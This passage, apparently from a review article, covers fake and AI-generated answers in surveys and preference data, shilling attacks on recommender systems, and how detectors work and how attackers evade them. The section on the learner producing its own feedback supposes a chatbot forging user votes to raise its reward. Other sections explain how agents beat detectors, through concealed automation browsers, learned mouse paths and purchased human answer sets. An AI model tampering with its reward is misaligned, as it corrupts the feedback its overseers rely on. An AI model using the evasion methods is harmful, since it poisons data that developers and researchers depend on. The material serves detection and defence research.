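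The suspicious responses also changed a result. Respondents who failed the tests rated using AI in surveys as more ethical than the others did, with an average of 2.47 against 1.04. This pulled the Mechanical Turk average well above the in-person one, and removing those respondents closed most of the gap. But people who use AI to fill in surveys presumably do find it acceptable, so if some of the flagged respondents had done this, removing them also removed sincere opinions.

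Researchers can easily mistake unusual data for fake data. In 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots had entered one of their Prolific datasets, partly because of patterns in the response times. Chetverikov (2026) replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual response times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that their markers were not enough to establish that bots were present, but they still consider such studies vulnerable.

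A lot of apparent bot activity comes from people. Litman's team showed pictures of everyday objects to the holders of suspicious Mechanical Turk accounts, and 96% used Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Video interviews then confirmed that people were behind such accounts. Many knew little English and were taking surveys for the money.

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analysed a survey of 11,114 people who had signed up online. Of these, 18% claimed at least one thing that is almost certainly false, such as having visited the International Space Station. Only 1% of the written answers looked like AI output, although subtler AI answers may have gone undetected, and the survey dates from November 2024. Bogus respondents tend to say yes, claim that they voted for the winner, and describe themselves as young or Hispanic, rather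 than answer at random. If these data were used to model what young adults want, the model would learn partly from people who only claim to be young.

Westwood told the Association for Psychological Science that people rushing through surveys for the reward are probably still the most common kind of fraud. The two sides therefore disagree less about current fraud than their exchange suggests. Their main disagreement is over how well platforms could keep out a determined attacker, which neither has tested on a live panel.

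### People who delegate some of their answers

Delegation to a chatbot is easier to observe, because the chatbot keeps a record. Sehgal and colleagues examined histories donated by 408 workers, who made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but it helped with only 1% of all submissions. The rate did not rise detectably over the three years.

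Twenty-one workers, or 5% of the total, accounted for 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions. Without them, the overall rate would have been 0.4%. The published figures imply that even these workers used ChatGPT on only about 6% of their submissions. Removing a few accounts could therefore prevent most of the assisted submissions, if someone could identify those accounts in advance.

There is currently little sign that anybody detects AI-assisted submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of them for payment, almost the same rate as for unassisted ones. They also paid for all 60 submissions in which the worker's own chat showed that the study prohibited AI. Prolific offers an optional detector for AI assistance, but it screens only written answers. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which is the form most preference data take.

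Much higher figures come from particular tasks. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Copying a question does not prove that a chatbot answered it, but open questions do tempt people to use one. Both figures can be right, since a habit can be common on a few tasks but rare across all of a worker's tasks.

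The sample could make the estimate too high or too low. All 408 people used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the estimate. About three quarters of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month, and leaving out those services lowers it. Of 767 people who had donated their chats, 425 agreed to share their work records as well. People who used AI heavily on studies had a reason to refuse, though those who refused used ChatGPT about as often each day as those who agreed. Sehgal and colleagues could see what ChatGPT wrote but not what the worker submitted.

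The 1% figure should not be assumed to hold for people who label data for chatbots. Assistance was more likely on longer and better-paid tasks, and writing a critique of several chatbot replies takes longer than ticking boxes. In a pool as small as the 70 annotators mentioned earlier, a few heavy users would also affect a much larger share of the data.

### Fake users of recommender systems

A recommender system learns from ratings and clicks, which anyone who opens an account can supply. Many of these systems suggest items that similar users liked. An attacker can exploit this by creating a fake profile that gives a high rating to the product they want to promote and ordinary-looking ratings to other items, so that the system treats the account as similar to many real ones. Early attackers filled in the other ratings at random or with averages, which made the profiles look alike.

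A generative adversarial network can produce more varied profiles. It consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into a profile. The discriminator D, a detector that trains together with the generator, looks at a profile x and estimates the probability that it is real. They compete over one quantity:

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real profiles in the first term and over generated ones in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the sum, by giving real profiles a high probability and fakes a low one. It adjusts the generator to decrease the sum, by producing fakes that the discriminator gives a high probability. If fans of one science-fiction film usually rate its sequel lower, a fake profile with equal ratings for both will be easier to detect, so the generator learns to copy the pattern.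 If the generator ever matched the real profiles perfectly, the discriminator's best output would be one half for every profile.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020) applied this to recommender systems in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*. Their attack, AUSH, starts from part of a real user's ratings and has the generator fill in ratings for some other items. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator, stay close to real users' ratings, and help promote the target item. These aims conflict, because a fake profile that matched genuine behaviour perfectly would not promote the target. The discriminator also belongs to the attacker, so a profile that fools it may not fool the platform's detector.

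Language models have since reduced what an attacker has to know. A generative adversarial network must be trained on many real profiles, whereas a language model can already predict roughly which films the same person would like and what a fan would write about them. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that chooses items, rates them and writes matching reviews. ("Shilling" is the older name for planting fake customers.) The agent affected recommendations more than earlier attacks that needed similarly little knowledge, and it was harder to detect. These experiments used research datasets, so they don't show how many fake profiles real services contain.

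### When the learner produces the feedback

So far the fakes have come from outside the system that learns from them. In theory, that system could also produce them itself, if it can reach the place where people's feedback is recorded.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) analysed a general version of this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what people want, from the observed reward, which is the number the learner receives. The two agree in most situations, but in some the observed number is wrong. Suppose a chatbot earns a thumbs-up from 80% of its users by helping them, for an observed reward of 0.8. If it could enter the votes itself, its observed reward would rise to 1.0, while the true reward might be zero. A learner that maximises observed reward would enter the votes because doing so scores higher,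 even if it had no wish to deceive anyone.

Aiming at the true reward would not be enough, because the learner receives 1.0 whether users are delighted or the votes are forged, and its observations alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A policy's regret is the amount by which its true reward falls short of the best achievable. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the learner cannot rule out any possible true reward or any possible corruption, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. To do better, the learner needs further assumptions, for example that it can also learn about the reward in one situation from evidence gathered in others.

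Whether a real system could gain this way depends on how its developer trains it. In the two-step method described at the start, the preference model usually stays fixed while the chatbot trains, so a forged vote would not change any score during that run. The chatbot could still gain by finding replies that the preference model overrates, but that doesn't require fake behaviour. It would gain from forging votes only if new feedback keeps updating the preference model and training rewards the chatbot for the higher scores that follow. The chatbot would also need some way to submit votes, such as a web browser and an account.

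Westwood's experiments suggest that a language model with such access could fill in a feedback form convincingly. They are not evidence that one would do so without instructions, and the theorem does not predict how often it would happen. If a model did this, the generator and the learner would be the same program, and what it learned about people's preferences could make its fakes more convincing.

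## How a detector separates people from imitations

A company that suspects some of its data is fake has to decide which records to keep. The best possible rule requires information the company doesn't have, so real detectors approximate it.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

Let h(x) be the probability that a genuine person produces behaviour x, and f(x) the probability that the attacker's generator produces it. The behaviour could be a single choice or a whole account's history. Suppose the fake share is ε, removing a genuine record costs the company C_remove, and keeping a fake costs C_keep. Flagging x is a mistake only if the record is genuine, so its expected cost is proportional to C_remove × (1 − ε)h(x). Keeping x is a mistake only if the record is fake, so its expected cost is proportional to C_keep × εf(x). Flagging is therefore cheaper when

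f(x) / h(x) > (C_remove / C_keep) × (1 − ε) / ε

The left side is the likelihood ratio. Suppose 30% of honest raters pick the reply that names the painkiller brand, while the program always picks it. The ratio for that choice is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If four of 70 accounts are fake, and keeping a fake record is as bad as losing a genuine one, the threshold is 66/4 = 16.5, so the company should keep the choice. If keeping a fake is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to 1.65 and the company should discard the choice, even though it will also discard the same choice from 30% of its honest raters.

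Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for any given false positive rate (the fraction of genuine behaviour that a detector wrongly marks as fake), a threshold on the ratio f(x)/h(x) catches as many fakes as any rule can. Flagging x adds h(x) to the false positive rate and f(x) to the fraction of fakes caught, so the best rule flags the behaviour with the highest f(x)/h(x) first and continues down the ranking until it reaches the permitted false positive rate.

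Nobody knows either distribution. The company may have records from people it trusts, but the human distribution h depends on who those people are and what they are answering. Even 20 questions with two options each allow more than a million patterns of answers, so the company can't count how often people give each one. The fake distribution is harder to estimate because the attacker chooses the generator and can replace it at any time. *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2024) explains that a detector must then estimate the ratio from samples, along with the threshold that gives the desired false positive rate.

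### Ways to approximate the ratio

The most direct way to separate people from fakes is to train a classifier on examples of both. Its output approximates the ratio for the generators in the training data, and the company has to assume that new generators will behave similarly. Even without new generators, fakes can be harder to detect when they come from a variety of sources. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to recognise ratings and choices made by language models. They measured success with F1, a percentage that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct. On one dataset, F1 fell from 99.8% to 66.9% when the fakes came from a mixture of models, although the training data contained the same mixture.

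A company without examples of fakes can model people alone and flag whatever is unusual. It then ranks behaviour by 1/h(x) instead of f(x)/h(x). Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, point out that the two give the same ranking only if f is constant, that is, if fakes are spread evenly over everything people might do. A language model is more likely to concentrate on typical answers. An outlier detector would then miss the fakes and flag eccentric people.

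Their alternative also uses the unscreened data. If m(x) is the probability of x in the unscreened mixture, then

m(x) / h(x) = (1 − ε) + ε × f(x) / h(x)

The right side rises with f(x)/h(x), so both ratios rank behaviour by suspicion in the same order. The company can therefore train a classifier to tell its trusted set from the unscreened data, and use that classifier to find fakes. It doesn't need labelled fakes or even the value of ε, and the method can adapt to any generator already in the mixture. If fakes cluster on the same answer, that answer will be more frequent in the unscreened data than in the trusted set, and the classifier can learn this difference.

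The method assumes that the trusted people resemble the genuine people in the rest of the data. If the trusted set consists of the company's own staff, the classifier will partly learn to tell staff from everyone else. The method can also be less accurate when fakes are rare. Blanchard and colleagues show that an error in the substitute task can become up to 1/ε times as large in the real one, where ε is the fraction of records that are fake. If 1% are fake, the error can become up to 100 times as large.

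The company can also choose questions that people and machines answer differently. Affonso (2026), in *Brief Commentary*, turns weaknesses in how AI models process images into survey questions called cognitive traps. These traps caught 97.1% of 526 AI agents and flagged 4.1% of 1,007 people. Ordinary attention checks caught only 2.3% of the agents. The method assumes that an unseen generator has the same weaknesses. When Affonso tested 34 models released over two years, newer ones were not steadily harder to trap, because each new design removed some weaknesses and introduced others. This is encouraging for defenders, but they have to keep replacing the traps.

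A single answer is usually weak evidence, so detectors often pool evidence across an account's answers. If the answers are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three choices of the painkiller brand give a ratio of 37, well above the 16.5 threshold. But if the same 30% of honest raters choose that brand every time, three choices are no more suspicious than one. Pooling does help in practice. On a dataset of pairwise comparisons, Li and colleagues raised F1 from 63.9% for single judgements to 85.0% for groups of 16 from the same judge.

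Pooling assumes that one author produced everything in the account. That is false for people who delegate occasionally, such as the heaviest ChatGPT users in Sehgal and colleagues' data, who completed most of their submissions without it. Pooling would also help the painkiller program avoid detection, because its few dishonest answers would barely change a suspicion score averaged over thousands of ordinary ones.

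Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, score accounts by how much more they agree with other workers than a language model's answers would predict. The company has a language model answer the questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. Within a group, an account gains a point for agreeing with another worker on the same question. It loses a point if its answer matches the one that worker gave to a different question in the group. An account that copies the model gives nearly the same answer throughout a group, so its gains and losses roughly cancel. Someone who judges each question separately should gain more than they lose.

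The researchers tested the detector on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies, replacing some workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some guessed, and some almost always gave the most common answer. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the same method without the language model's answers.

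The method works best when the company uses the same language model as the cheats. Some of the original workers scored below the average cheat. Zhang, Pang and colleagues also warn that catching workers who form an honest opinion and then distort it may take many independently checked answers. The painkiller program would probably score well, since its answers match people's on almost everything.

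### Signals in the answers and around them

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, compared several signals in 250 people who took a survey about drones and privacy. They looked first at copying and pasting. Nearly a third of respondents did one or the other at least once, so a single event is weak evidence. They flagged anyone who both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. These criteria applied to 8% of respondents to the basic survey on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

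The content of the answers differed too. When the survey asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged respondents named a scientist, often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153. When asked for the shape of a red ball, flagged respondents tended to write "sphere" or "spherical", while the others tended to write "round" or "circle". Flagged respondents' longer answers also resembled one another more closely, which a detector can find only by comparing respondents.

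Timing was less useful. Flagged respondents took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although the difference was not statistically significant. A rule that removes people who finish too fast would therefore miss most of them. Mouse clicks barely differed, and frequent switching between browser tabs produced many false positives and false negatives. A program like Westwood's also imitates typing and mouse movements, so input events are mainly useful for detecting people who consult a chatbot by hand.

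These comparisons don't measure accuracy, because nobody knew who had used AI. Someone who writes answers in a separate editor and pastes them in would look like a chatbot user. The published figures also imply that 41 of the 46 flagged people came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 came from Prolific, so some of the apparent differences between AI and human answers may be differences between the two platforms.

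Preference data often contain no text written by the judge, only a rating or a choice. Li and colleagues designed their detector for this case. It combines the scores with features of the replies being judged, such as their length, style and complexity. Language models tend to reward these features more than people do, so scores that follow them too closely suggest that the judge is a model.

Detailed ratings are much easier to classify than simple choices. On peer reviews that scored papers on five aspects, F1 was 97.2%, but it fell to 72.3% when the detector had only one of the five scores. On pairwise comparisons, F1 fell from 72.9% to 57.7% when the researchers reduced graded preferences to a choice between the two sides. Developers usually make the same reduction before training, so they should run a detector before they reduce the data.

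Models that rank higher with human voters were also harder to detect. This is expected from the likelihood ratio, which provides less evidence for telling a model from a person when their judgements are closer. Language models therefore become harder to screen out as they become better substitutes for human raters.

### Detecting written answers

Written answers give a detector more material but don't guarantee a low false positive rate. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) compared two methods on seven surveys. Four dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so every flag on those answers counted as a false positive.

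One method asks a language model whether an answer is AI-generated. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrongly flagged about 6% of the 2021 answers on average, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrongly flagged more than 40%. The stronger models were therefore not better detectors here, although all three are now old. The other method has language models answer the survey questions in advance, then measures how close each respondent's answer is in meaning to these "signatures". At the strictest threshold, it flagged less than 0.5% of the 2021 answers and 2–3% of those from 2023 and 2024.

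On the later surveys, GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged about 31%. Without the true labels, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from false positives and how much from fakes that the signatures missed. Detection by signature also relies on the assumption that the attacker's model, given the attacker's instructions, writes something close to what the company's models wrote. That assumption is reasonable when someone pastes in the question and copies the reply, but not when a program plays an invented person.

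*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) separates human answers from three kinds of AI-assisted answers in a benchmark called ASURRE. The human answers come from three surveys from before 2020, so people must have written them. In revision, a model polishes a person's answer but keeps its meaning. In full generation, a model writes an answer from the question alone. In persona-based completion, a model reads all of a real respondent's answers and writes a description of that person's style, effort and main themes. An AI agent then fills in the whole survey as that person, and a final step removes typical signs of AI writing.

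The researchers ran six existing text detectors, most of which measure how predictable the words are to a language model. They also built a simple detector that uses four features of a respondent's whole set of answers: the length of the shortest answer, how much the lengths vary, how closely the answers match the questions in meaning, and how many questions the respondent answered. This detector compares these features with those of five respondents from the same survey who are known to be human, and scores each respondent by the largest deviation in the direction typical of AI.

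| Survey | Revision: best text detector | Full generation: best text detector | Persona: best text detector | Persona: whole-respondent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD students | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Researchers' use of social media | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Mental health in the tech industry | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The figures in the table are AUCs. Those for personas are averages over four versions of the agent, three of which were told to skip questions, write less or do both. The text detectors identified full generation well but did only slightly better than chance on personas, even though the table shows only the best of the six detectors in each case. The agent's individual answers were convincing, but the way it handled the survey as a whole was less so. In the mental health survey, the typical person answered two of the ten open questions, while the agent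 with no extra instructions typically answered all ten.

An AUC of 0.75 is still too low for automatic removal. At a 5% false positive rate, the new detector caught 28% of the persona-based fakes, compared with 12% for the best text detectors. On the social media survey, telling the agent both to skip questions and to write less lowered the AUC to 0.56. Average AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.65 when the five known people used as references came from a different survey. Replacing two of the five with AI respondents lowered it less, to 0.69.

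The new detector is an outlier method that also assumes the direction in which fakes deviate. When Wang and colleagues gave a simple classifier five examples of fakes as well as five people, AUC rose to 0.86. Even a few examples from the right generator can therefore help a lot, though an attacker has no reason to supply them. The features also require each person to answer several open questions, so they don't carry over directly to pairwise choices.

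### Questions about human judgement

Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026), in *Just Be Human*, report much better results with a chosen set of questions, 11 classic tests of cognitive bias (systematic patterns in how people judge and decide). In one test, respondents read that the number 65 came up at random and then estimate what percentage of African countries belong to the United Nations. In others, they judge whether a larger or smaller hospital records more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys, choose between a certain loss and a gamble, or guess how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" appear in four pages of a novel.

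The detector learns which combinations of answers people give and which ones language models give, rather than checking whether an answer is correct or biased. It therefore doesn't rely on people outperforming machines, unlike tests that stop working once the machines catch up.

The researchers recruited 1,000 English speakers through Prolific and kept 914 after excluding people who failed an attention check, took longer than 15 minutes or had other problems. They also collected 2,574 sets of answers from 12 language models and Westwood's survey-taking system. They rebuilt only the part of that system that chooses answers, using the same o4-mini model and 200 invented people. The classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a random sample of the data and then vote. It used the standard settings and had no information about timing or typing.

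To test the detector on unfamiliar machines, they trained it 13 times, each time leaving out one language model or Westwood's system, together with one thirteenth of the people. They then tested it on what they had left out. The mean AUC was 0.993, the lowest was 0.982, and the AUC for Westwood's system was 0.983. At the threshold that caught 95% of the fakes, the detector wrongly flagged an average of 1.3% of people. With only the three most useful questions, the mean AUC was still 0.993 and the false positive rate was 1.9%.

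The researchers also trained the detector on nine older models and tested it on three newer ones, ChatGPT 6 Astra, Claude 5.0 Opus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The AUC was 0.991, and stayed at about 0.99 when they excluded older models made by the same company as the tested model from the training data. They then made the test harder by removing some easy clues. No human participant had answered "I don't know", but Westwood's system had done so at least once for 84 of its invented people, so the researchers removed that option and collected the answers again.

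This is strong evidence that the detector generalises to new language models, but much weaker evidence about how well it handles attackers, because no attacker in the study was built to beat it. The 12 language models answered each question in a separate request, and the researchers then assembled the answers into sets. Only Westwood's system was designed to impersonate people, and Westwood built it to pass ordinary survey checks a year before this detector existed.

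Such an attacker would have to match both the spread of human answers to each question and the correlations between one person's answers. Giving the textbook biased answer every time would not do that. But if the questions stay the same, the attacker doesn't need a good model of human judgement. Dgani and colleagues published their questions and paid each participant £1.35, so an attacker could collect 1,000 genuine sets of answers for about £1,350 plus fees. Assigning one set to each fake account would match the human distribution almost exactly.

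Dgani and colleagues suggest rotating the questions, which would make copying harder because an attacker would have to predict how people answer questions that have no recorded answers available. The test also checks only whoever answers those 11 questions, so a person could pass it and then leave the rest of the work to a program.

### When the detector removes real people

The 1.3% false positive rate applies to attentive English speakers with good records on Prolific. The rate may be higher for other people, and a detector that removes some groups more than others changes which preferences the data reflect.

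Suppose 1,000 genuine people choose between replies A and B, and 520 of them prefer A. A detector wrongly flags 10% of the people who prefer A and 1% of those who prefer B. Removing them leaves about 468 votes for A and 475 for B, so B now leads. The data contain no fakes at all, and the overall false positive rate is less than 6%. In general, if a fraction p of people prefer A and the detector wrongly removes fractions a and b of the two groups, the ranking flips when

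p(1 − a) < (1 − p)(1 − b)

If a and b are equal, the removals shrink the dataset but don't change the split. A difference between a and b biases the split, and you can't detect that difference from a single overall false positive rate. Like fake votes, this bias is especially likely to change the result of a close contest.

A detector is most likely to cause this bias when it uses the preference itself as evidence. If the company discards every choice of the painkiller brand, it removes the program's votes along with those of the 30% of honest raters who liked that reply, so the preference for the other reply looks unanimous. An outlier detector has a similar effect on any rare taste. Scoring people by how often they agree with others can also penalise a sincere minority, because its members have fewer peers who share their view.

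A detection signal can correlate with people's answers even if it isn't computed from them. In Xu and Malkin's survey, respondents flagged mainly for copying and pasting differed from the rest on six of nine opinion questions. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Removing these answers improves the data if they came from chatbots or careless clicking, but if some came from real people who happened to paste their text, it makes the public look more worried about privacy than it is.

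Language background is another possible source of bias. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Liang and colleagues that detectors based on word predictability disproportionately flag essays by non-native English writers. Wang and colleagues' own whole-respondent detector did not show this pattern in the two larger comparisons. In the PhD survey, it flagged 0.6% of non-native speakers and 2.4% of native speakers. In the mental health survey, it flagged about 14% of non-native speakers, but there were only ten, too few to support a conclusion.

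A company could look for this problem by running its detector on the trusted set and comparing the false positive rates for people who gave different answers. This is difficult for small groups. If 5% of a 200-person trusted set holds a minority view, the company has only ten people from whom to estimate how often its detector removes that view. Wang and colleagues recommend having a person review flagged responses instead of rejecting them automatically. A reviewer would probably clear someone who pasted text from their own notes, but would find it hard to judge a response when the only evidence against it is an unusual preference.

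## What happens when attackers respond to the detector

An attacker could buy 1,000 genuine sets of answers for £1,350 to get past the 11-question test that Dgani and colleagues built, but would do so only if the surviving accounts were worth more. Researchers treat this as a game in which the defender chooses a detector, the attacker pays to change the fakes so that they pass, and the defender retrains the detector on the new fakes. How well the detector works after the attacker's move depends largely on what each disguise costs.

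### What a disguise costs

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes an early version of this game for spam filters. The filter treats the features of a message as independent, adds up their log-likelihood ratios, and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer can change any feature at a cost, and looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. The spammer makes those changes if they cost less than the gain from getting the message through, and otherwise sends the message unaltered.

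The operator of the painkiller program faces the same choice. Suppose the company's detector gives each account suspicion points and removes any account with more than five. Each of the program's accounts has nine:

| Feature of the account | Points | Cost of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at a constant pace | 3 | $1 |
| Nearly always picks the longer reply | 3 | $4 |
| Always picks the painkiller brand | 3 | $12 |

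To pass, an account must lose at least four points, so the attacker has to hide two features. The cheapest pair to hide costs $5. The attacker will pay that if a surviving account is worth $10, and the account then passes with three points. If the account is worth only $4, the attacker doesn't pay and the company removes it. Hiding the brand preference costs the most because the attacker loses a vote with every honest answer about back pain.

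If the company lowers the limit to two points, the attacker gives up because hiding all three features would cost $17, but the company also removes every honest rater who has three, four or five points. It would do better to make human timing harder to imitate. If that raised the cost of hiding the constant pace from $1 to $7, the cheapest pair of features to hide would cost $11, and the attacker would give up without the company removing any more honest raters.

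The company can also allow for the disguise in advance. If f(x) is the probability that the generator produces behaviour x, then after the attacker's changes the probability of seeing behaviour x′ is

f_new(x′) = the sum of f(x) over every x that the attacker would turn into x′

(including x′ itself, if the attacker would leave it unchanged). The company then uses f_new instead of f in the likelihood ratio. An account that varies its pace, shows no preference for long replies and still always picks the brand becomes more suspicious, because a disguised program would behave that way.

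Dalvi and colleagues tested how spam filters perform when spammers adapt to them, using 2,412 genuine messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They counted blocking a genuine message as ten times worse than missing a spam message. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, but it missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each. A filter designed to allow for the added words missed 93 and blocked no genuine messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and a filter designed to allow for the synonyms missed 164.

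These conditions favoured the defender, who knew the spammer's costs and strategy exactly, while the spammer assumed that the filter was still the ordinary one. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) drops the assumption that the spammer is unaware of the new filter. In its game, the defender publishes a rule and the other player reads it before responding. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a rejected player gains 2 by getting accepted and will change their behaviour only if the change costs less than 2. The defender should therefore choose the rule that works best after people have responded to it, even if another rule would be more accurate on unaltered behaviour.

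Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that predicts pupils' success from the number of books at home. This may work until parents hear about it and buy books that nobody reads. Their only cost is the price of the extra books. For costs with this kind of simple structure, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets as close as desired to the best achievable accuracy. For arbitrary costs, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard.

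A company can only guess at an attacker's costs, but a rough guess may be enough. The method outperformed a standard classifier on review spam from a Brazilian social network, even when the researchers' cost estimates were substantially wrong and spammers changed their behaviour only a little.

Honest people may have to respond to the detector too. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts the effort that qualified people spend on getting accepted as a separate burden. A rater who hears that quick answers look suspicious might wait before each click, which wastes time without improving the answer.

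### A perfect score that depended on the software

A program that fills in feedback forms has to operate a web page, and the page can record mouse and keyboard activity. In July 2026, detectors that used these records achieved a perfect score against AI agents. By November, other researchers had built an agent that evaded several such detectors.

In their July study, *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated the Chrome browser through Playwright, a widely used automation tool. They trained detectors on these sessions, on recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, and on simulated older bots. They then tested the detectors against five levels of evasion, from no disguise, through rule-based and machine-generated mouse paths, to replays of real people's cursor movements.

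The detectors missed no agents in 22,990 predictions, but those predictions came from ten passes over the same 2,299 sessions, and the detectors had trained on most of the undisguised ones. The 1,274 disguised sessions are better evidence. The detectors caught all of them, including 524 replays of human movements.

The signal came from the automation software, Playwright. A physical mouse produces a continuous stream of small movements and scroll-wheel signals, which Playwright does not reproduce, and replaying a human's mouse path didn't restore them. The detectors caught every agent even without the features designed to measure pauses for thought, which Choudhary and colleagues had expected to be informative. They describe the signal as an artefact of automation and exclude attackers who avoid such tools. All five levels used the same software, so a perfect score on them is little evidence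 that the detectors would catch an attacker who changes it.

In the November study, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) did change it. They built a browser that conceals signs of automation, and trained generators on recordings of people to produce typing and mouse movements. They tested detectors they had trained themselves and some that other researchers had released, but not the July detectors, so the results don't directly show how those would have performed. The table gives the AUC for telling individual stretches of generated typing or mouse movement from human ones.

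| Fakes used in training | Fakes used in the test | Typing | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older imitators | Older imitators | 0.998–0.999 | 0.9999 |
| Older imitators | New generators | 0.500 | 0.494 |
| New generators | New generators | 0.681 | 0.720 |

Detectors trained on the older imitators, which follow hand-written rules, had learned the peculiarities of those rules and did no better than chance on the new output. Training on the new output restored part of their ability to separate human from fake behaviour, but an AUC of about 0.7 is too low for automatic removal. The human data for the mouse test came from only three people, so the mouse result in particular may not hold for other people.

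To evade a detector that combined behaviour with checks on the browser, the attacker needed both a modified browser and learned behaviour. The detector flagged all 12 sessions that had learned behaviour in an ordinary browser, and all 12 that had the modified browser but ordinary automated input. It flagged none of the 12 that had both. This is a small sample, and a detector that catches 20% of such sessions would still miss all 12 about 7% of the time.

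Timing between actions still distinguished the program from people. A detector trained on mouse features reached an AUC of 0.986 on complete form-filling sessions, even though the program's mouse movements were as fast and as straight as people's. The program paused for a median of 15.5 milliseconds between reaching a button and pressing it, compared with 58 milliseconds for people. When the researchers gave the program pauses of human length, the AUC fell to 0.782.

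The program also responded more regularly than people did when a form revealed a new question. It took between 3.28 and 4.17 seconds, with an average of 3.74, while people took between 2.15 and 9.02, with an average of 4.72. This delay includes the time the program needs to read the page and plan, so it may be harder to disguise than the pause before a click. But the samples are tiny, with six human sessions and five program runs in this comparison, and 11 human sessions and ten program runs in the mouse test. The people were all researchers who had written an earlier study of agent detection.

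### When retraining settles and when it cycles

A company that retrains its detector on the attacker's new output must expect the attacker to respond again. Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of their spam game and found that the filter's performance kept alternating between two values instead of settling.

The cause was the innocent-looking words. The spammer adds them to every message, so the retrained filter stops treating them as innocent. The spammer then switches to other words. The next filter trains on spam without the original words, so it treats them as innocent again, and the spammer goes back to them.

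*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose use changes the data they will train on next. One of its examples also cycles, and can be restated for a detector. Let θ be the detector's estimate of the share of fakes that answer at a constant pace. If θ is at least one half, the detector screens for constant pace and every attacker varies it. If θ is lower, the detector ignores pace and every attacker goes back to a constant one, which is easier. Retraining sets θ to the share in the latest batch of fakes. If θ starts at 1, it alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

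Retraining does settle if attackers respond gradually enough. The condition depends on the ratio

ρ = (sensitivity × smoothness) / curvature

Sensitivity is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the detector's parameters. Smoothness is a limit on how fast the gradient of the training error can change when the parameters or the data change, so a lower number is better. Curvature is how sharply the training error rises as the parameters move away from their best values.

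Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ρ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable detector, one that doesn't change when the company retrains it on the data its use produces. Each round multiplies the distance to that detector by ρ or less. If ρ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value, while at 0.9 the same reduction can take 66 rounds. If ρ is 1 or more, retraining may never converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this field, notes that the guarantee also fails if the training error lacks the required smoothness or curvature.

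The cost rule tends to make sensitivity high, because a single attacker changes nothing until a disguise becomes worthwhile and then changes every fake at once. If many attackers act independently and have different costs, a small adjustment to the detector affects only a few of them, so the data shift gradually. Retraining is therefore probably more likely to settle when the fakes come from many people who want survey payments than when they come from one organised campaign.

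A better search method would not fix this in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model to sufficient precision is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. A company could bring ρ back below 1 by adding a penalty that keeps the detector's parameters small, because this increases the curvature. But Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a strong penalty can destroy the meaningful solutions, so the detector might become stable but detect little.

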